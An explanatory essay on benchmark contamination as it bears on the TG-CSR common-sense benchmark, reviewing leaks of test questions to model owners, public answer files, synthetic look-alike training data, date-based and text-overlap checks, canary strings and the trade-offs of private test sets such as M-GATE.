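Anyone can download the T0 models and run them on their own computers, so testing them doesn't have to reveal the questions to anyone else. A commercial model usually runs on its owner's computers, so evaluators have to send the owner every question, and the owner may keep them.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) describe a possible leak of this kind. FOMC, a dataset of financial text, came out in 2023, after OpenAI had collected the training data for its GPT-3 models. Yet the later GPT-3 models did notably well on it. FOMC's creators had tried these models on their data before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries to update the models. Outsiders cannot check this, and the later models may simply have been better.

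Organisers of a phased benchmark could easily cause such a leak themselves. If TG-CSR's team had used a commercial model to check how hard the dental cleaning questions were, the model's owner would have had the questions before the zero-shot phase opened.

The owner would still not have the answers, but that protects a common-sense test less than a test of most other subjects, because ordinary people can supply the answers. TG-CSR's annotators usually agreed with one another, so a contractor could probably label most of the test correctly.

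### Published answers

The answers to TG-CSR's later topics are now public, and the 2023 data paper suggests that developers use the dataset to "train or evaluate their models". That makes contamination possible but does not prove it happened.

The team's storage format makes accidental contamination less likely. For the question-answer version, one file contains the questions, another the candidate answers, and a third the correct labels. Each label is just a question number, an answer number, and a 1 or a 0, so a model trained on that file alone would learn nothing about the content of the questions or answers. The files also come in compressed archives, so a crawler would have to unpack them and match the numbers to the text, though a person preparing a fine-tuning dataset could do this with a few lines of code.

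A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat this separately from leaks into training data because it depends on the particular test run, so organisers cannot rule it out when they release a benchmark. Evaluators have to block the model's internet access or review its actions afterwards to see whether it found the answers.

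### Synthetic imitations

Developers now generate much of their training data with language models. They might ask a model to write thousands of everyday stories with questions and candidate answers, or to reword existing questions. TG-CSR did something similar by hand, rewriting its question-answer pairs as true/false statements. A model trained on the statement that one hour is long enough to put up a small tent has practically seen the answer to the original question.

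Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the effect of such look-alikes. They counted a training example as a look-alike if learning to solve it would be enough to solve a test question, however different the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, which its developers publish. They found look-alikes for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming site Codeforces.

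They then wrote look-alikes for half of the 250 questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, about the same as on the half with look-alikes. Accuracy on a separate set of detective stories stayed flat, but the model scored near chance there, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was specific to MuSR. Look-alikes of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, however, gave almost no benefit, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

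In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR look-alikes, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than copies trained without look-alikes. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the copy without look-alikes got worse. Four look-alikes per 10,000 examples matched the rate the researchers had estimated for a single MBPP question, but all the look-alikes together made up 5% of the data, a large share for one benchmark.

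Keeping a phased benchmark's later questions secret is therefore not enough to prevent score gains. Imitations of phase 1 questions could raise phase 4 scores without containing any phase 4 questions. The gain would probably be smaller than on MuSR, where both halves contained the same kinds of story.

### Datasets from before and after a model's training

Li and Flanigan looked for contamination by comparing dates. They tested 12 models, the latest from March 2023, on 16 text classification datasets. For each model and dataset, they checked whether the dataset came out before or after the developers collected the model's training data. They also checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label, which on TG-CSR would be "no".

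Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 involved a dataset older than the model's training data and 56 involved a newer one. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. In 51 of the 56 newer combinations, Li and Flanigan also failed to get the model to produce examples of the task, and only one of those 51 beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

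Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, to reduce the risk that newer datasets were harder. They also checked the accuracy of conventionally fine-tuned models on the remaining datasets and found no relationship with the year of release.

Task contamination is a form of test-task training. Researchers found 33 examples in the style of RTE, a sentence-pair dataset, in the fine-tuning data of Vicuna, an open model built on LLaMA. Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on RTE than LLaMA. However, Alpaca, another model built on LLaMA, gained 24.2% on a dataset for which they found no examples, so a gain over LLaMA does not prove contamination.

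The result of one in 51 is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because the open models stayed near the majority baseline on older datasets as well as newer ones. The test for whether a model could produce task examples is also loose, because it accepts any suitable example, including one that a capable model might invent from the instructions. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that comparing dates catches most contamination but also picks up improvements with other causes. Their finding that models rarely beat the baseline on new tasks covers only models from 2023 or earlier.

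### New questions in an old style

Researchers can control difficulty better by writing new questions to match an old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, which annotators wrote without help from language models.

The new problems were hard to tell from the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

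Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of 2024 scored about the same on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions. But even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

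A comparison like this detects only gains limited to the old questions. A model that had practised on thousands of similar arithmetic problems might improve equally on both sets and show no drop. A new phase of a benchmark also misses such gains, so fine-tuning every model on the same data is a useful additional check.

Training on the answers can have only a modest effect on a model's score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, in which the right choice depended on an arbitrary fact that the model could not work out. Singh fine-tuned one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half. This allowed Singh to compare scores on the same tasks with and without exposure, so differences in difficulty between tasks did not affect the comparison.

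Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing. With exposure, it rose only to between 28% and 36%, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. The gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The tasks are artificial, and other training methods might produce much larger effects. But the experiment shows that a model can train on an answer many times and still usually get it wrong. So finding TG-CSR's files in a model's training data would not show how much of the model's score came from them.

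### What each check can detect

A text-overlap check searches the training data for passages that also appear in the benchmark. The GPT-3 team, for example, looked for matches of 13 words in a row. The question about how long to spend outside a hotel has 13 words, so this filter would catch a verbatim copy. It would miss the team's true/false version, which shares at most seven consecutive words with the question. The question about putting up a small tent has 11 words, so the filter could miss even an exact copy.

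Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on the look-alikes they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces look-alikes, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together they removed 0.6% of the MBPP look-alikes. A match is therefore good evidence of contamination, but finding no match is not evidence that the data is clean. Only people with access to the training data can check for matches.

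Organisers can put a marker string, often called a canary, in every file of a benchmark. It is a long random code that developers can search for, so they can discard any document that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to complete the code. If it does, it has almost certainly trained on some document with the marker, though not necessarily on the answers. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the code, and it cannot detect paraphrases or imitations. None of the fields the data paper lists for TG-CSR's files contains a marker.

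Comparing a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff can reveal contamination without access to the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies this check to LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 dated programming problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each show a significant break in their scores at their own training cutoff, but not at the other models' cutoffs. Contamination is a more likely explanation than a general increase in difficulty, which would have affected all the models at the same dates.

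However, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that this signal, a drop in scores after the training cutoff, is easy to erase. When they had a language model reword LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, the clear drop disappeared. They also wrote two kinds of question from the same research papers. After the cutoff, scores mostly fell on fill-in-the-blank questions but rose by about 2 points on multi-step problems. A model can therefore show no drop even if it trained on the source of a question.

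This check is of limited use on TG-CSR. A model whose training data ended in late 2022 could have seen the phase 1 labels but not the public answers to the other three topics. If it scored higher on Chloe's holiday, the phase 1 topic, that might indicate contamination, or the topic might just be easier. For a model with a cutoff in 2024 or later, all four topics were public before the cutoff, so there is no later topic to compare against.

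### M-GATE's private questions

M-GATE, a language benchmark released in August 2026, keeps its scored questions private. It covers 30 languages and tests how well models spot grammatical errors and translate English sentences into another language and back. The paper *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) includes the methods, results and example questions that were never part of the test.

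The benchmark's developers have to send the test questions to the companies whose models they evaluate. Where a company offers terms that rule out training on the questions or storing them, the developers use those terms, but not every company offers them. They reuse the same questions for each new model, so the exposure accumulates. Some of it began before the benchmark opened, because the developers selected the grammar questions by testing sentences on a panel of models that included GPT-4o.

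M-GATE's main protection is that it never sends the correct answers. Half of the grammar sentences contain an error, but their order doesn't reveal which ones, and working out the labels would take a professional linguist. Withholding the answers would protect TG-CSR less, because any careful reader could supply most of them. M-GATE's scores show no sign of a serious leak so far, since most models do little better than chance on the grammar questions.

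Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents direct leakage of the questions and answers, but does not stop a model from training on the questions' sources or on similar material. M-GATE's linguists based many questions on mistakes that native speakers often make, which appear all over the web. Training on these mistakes may make the test harder, because models learn to accept them as normal.

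### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot rerun M-GATE's questions or look for mistakes in its answer key. Burkert and colleagues consider this acceptable because other teams can follow the published methods to build a similar test. They also had three professional linguists score 300 of the translations, and the average human score correlated well with the AI judges' average (0.78). That supports the translation scores, but readers still have to trust the team's own linguists on the grammar labels.

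TG-CSR makes all six annotators' ratings public, so anyone can see where the annotators disagreed and how often a "no" meant "not sure". An entrant who saw only an F1 score from CodaLab could not have learned this.

A benchmark can be kept secret for a limited time. GSM1k's creators promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95%. They also kept a few spare questions that they never sent to any company, in case the main set leaked. TG-CSR's organisers could have promised to release everything after phase 4. On the original schedule, outsiders would then have waited less than a year to check the results.

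### What "zero-shot" can still mean

"Zero-shot" describes only the test conditions, so a model with unknown training data may already have seen the questions. Release dates can sometimes rule this out. The T0 models came out before TG-CSR, so T0++'s score cannot have come from leaked answers, although its training had given it practice with yes-or-no questions. If a current commercial model took the dental cleaning test, nobody outside the company could say whether it had trained on the answers. Angulo and colleagues propose a form for reporting scores that accepts "unknown" as an entry for contamination, which would be the accurate entry in this case.

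How much this matters depends on what the model saw. A model trained on many everyday questions will probably also do better on its users' questions, so its zero-shot score may still be a fair guide to how useful it is. But memorising a specific answer, such as when Mary should book her dental appointments, won't help it answer other users' questions.
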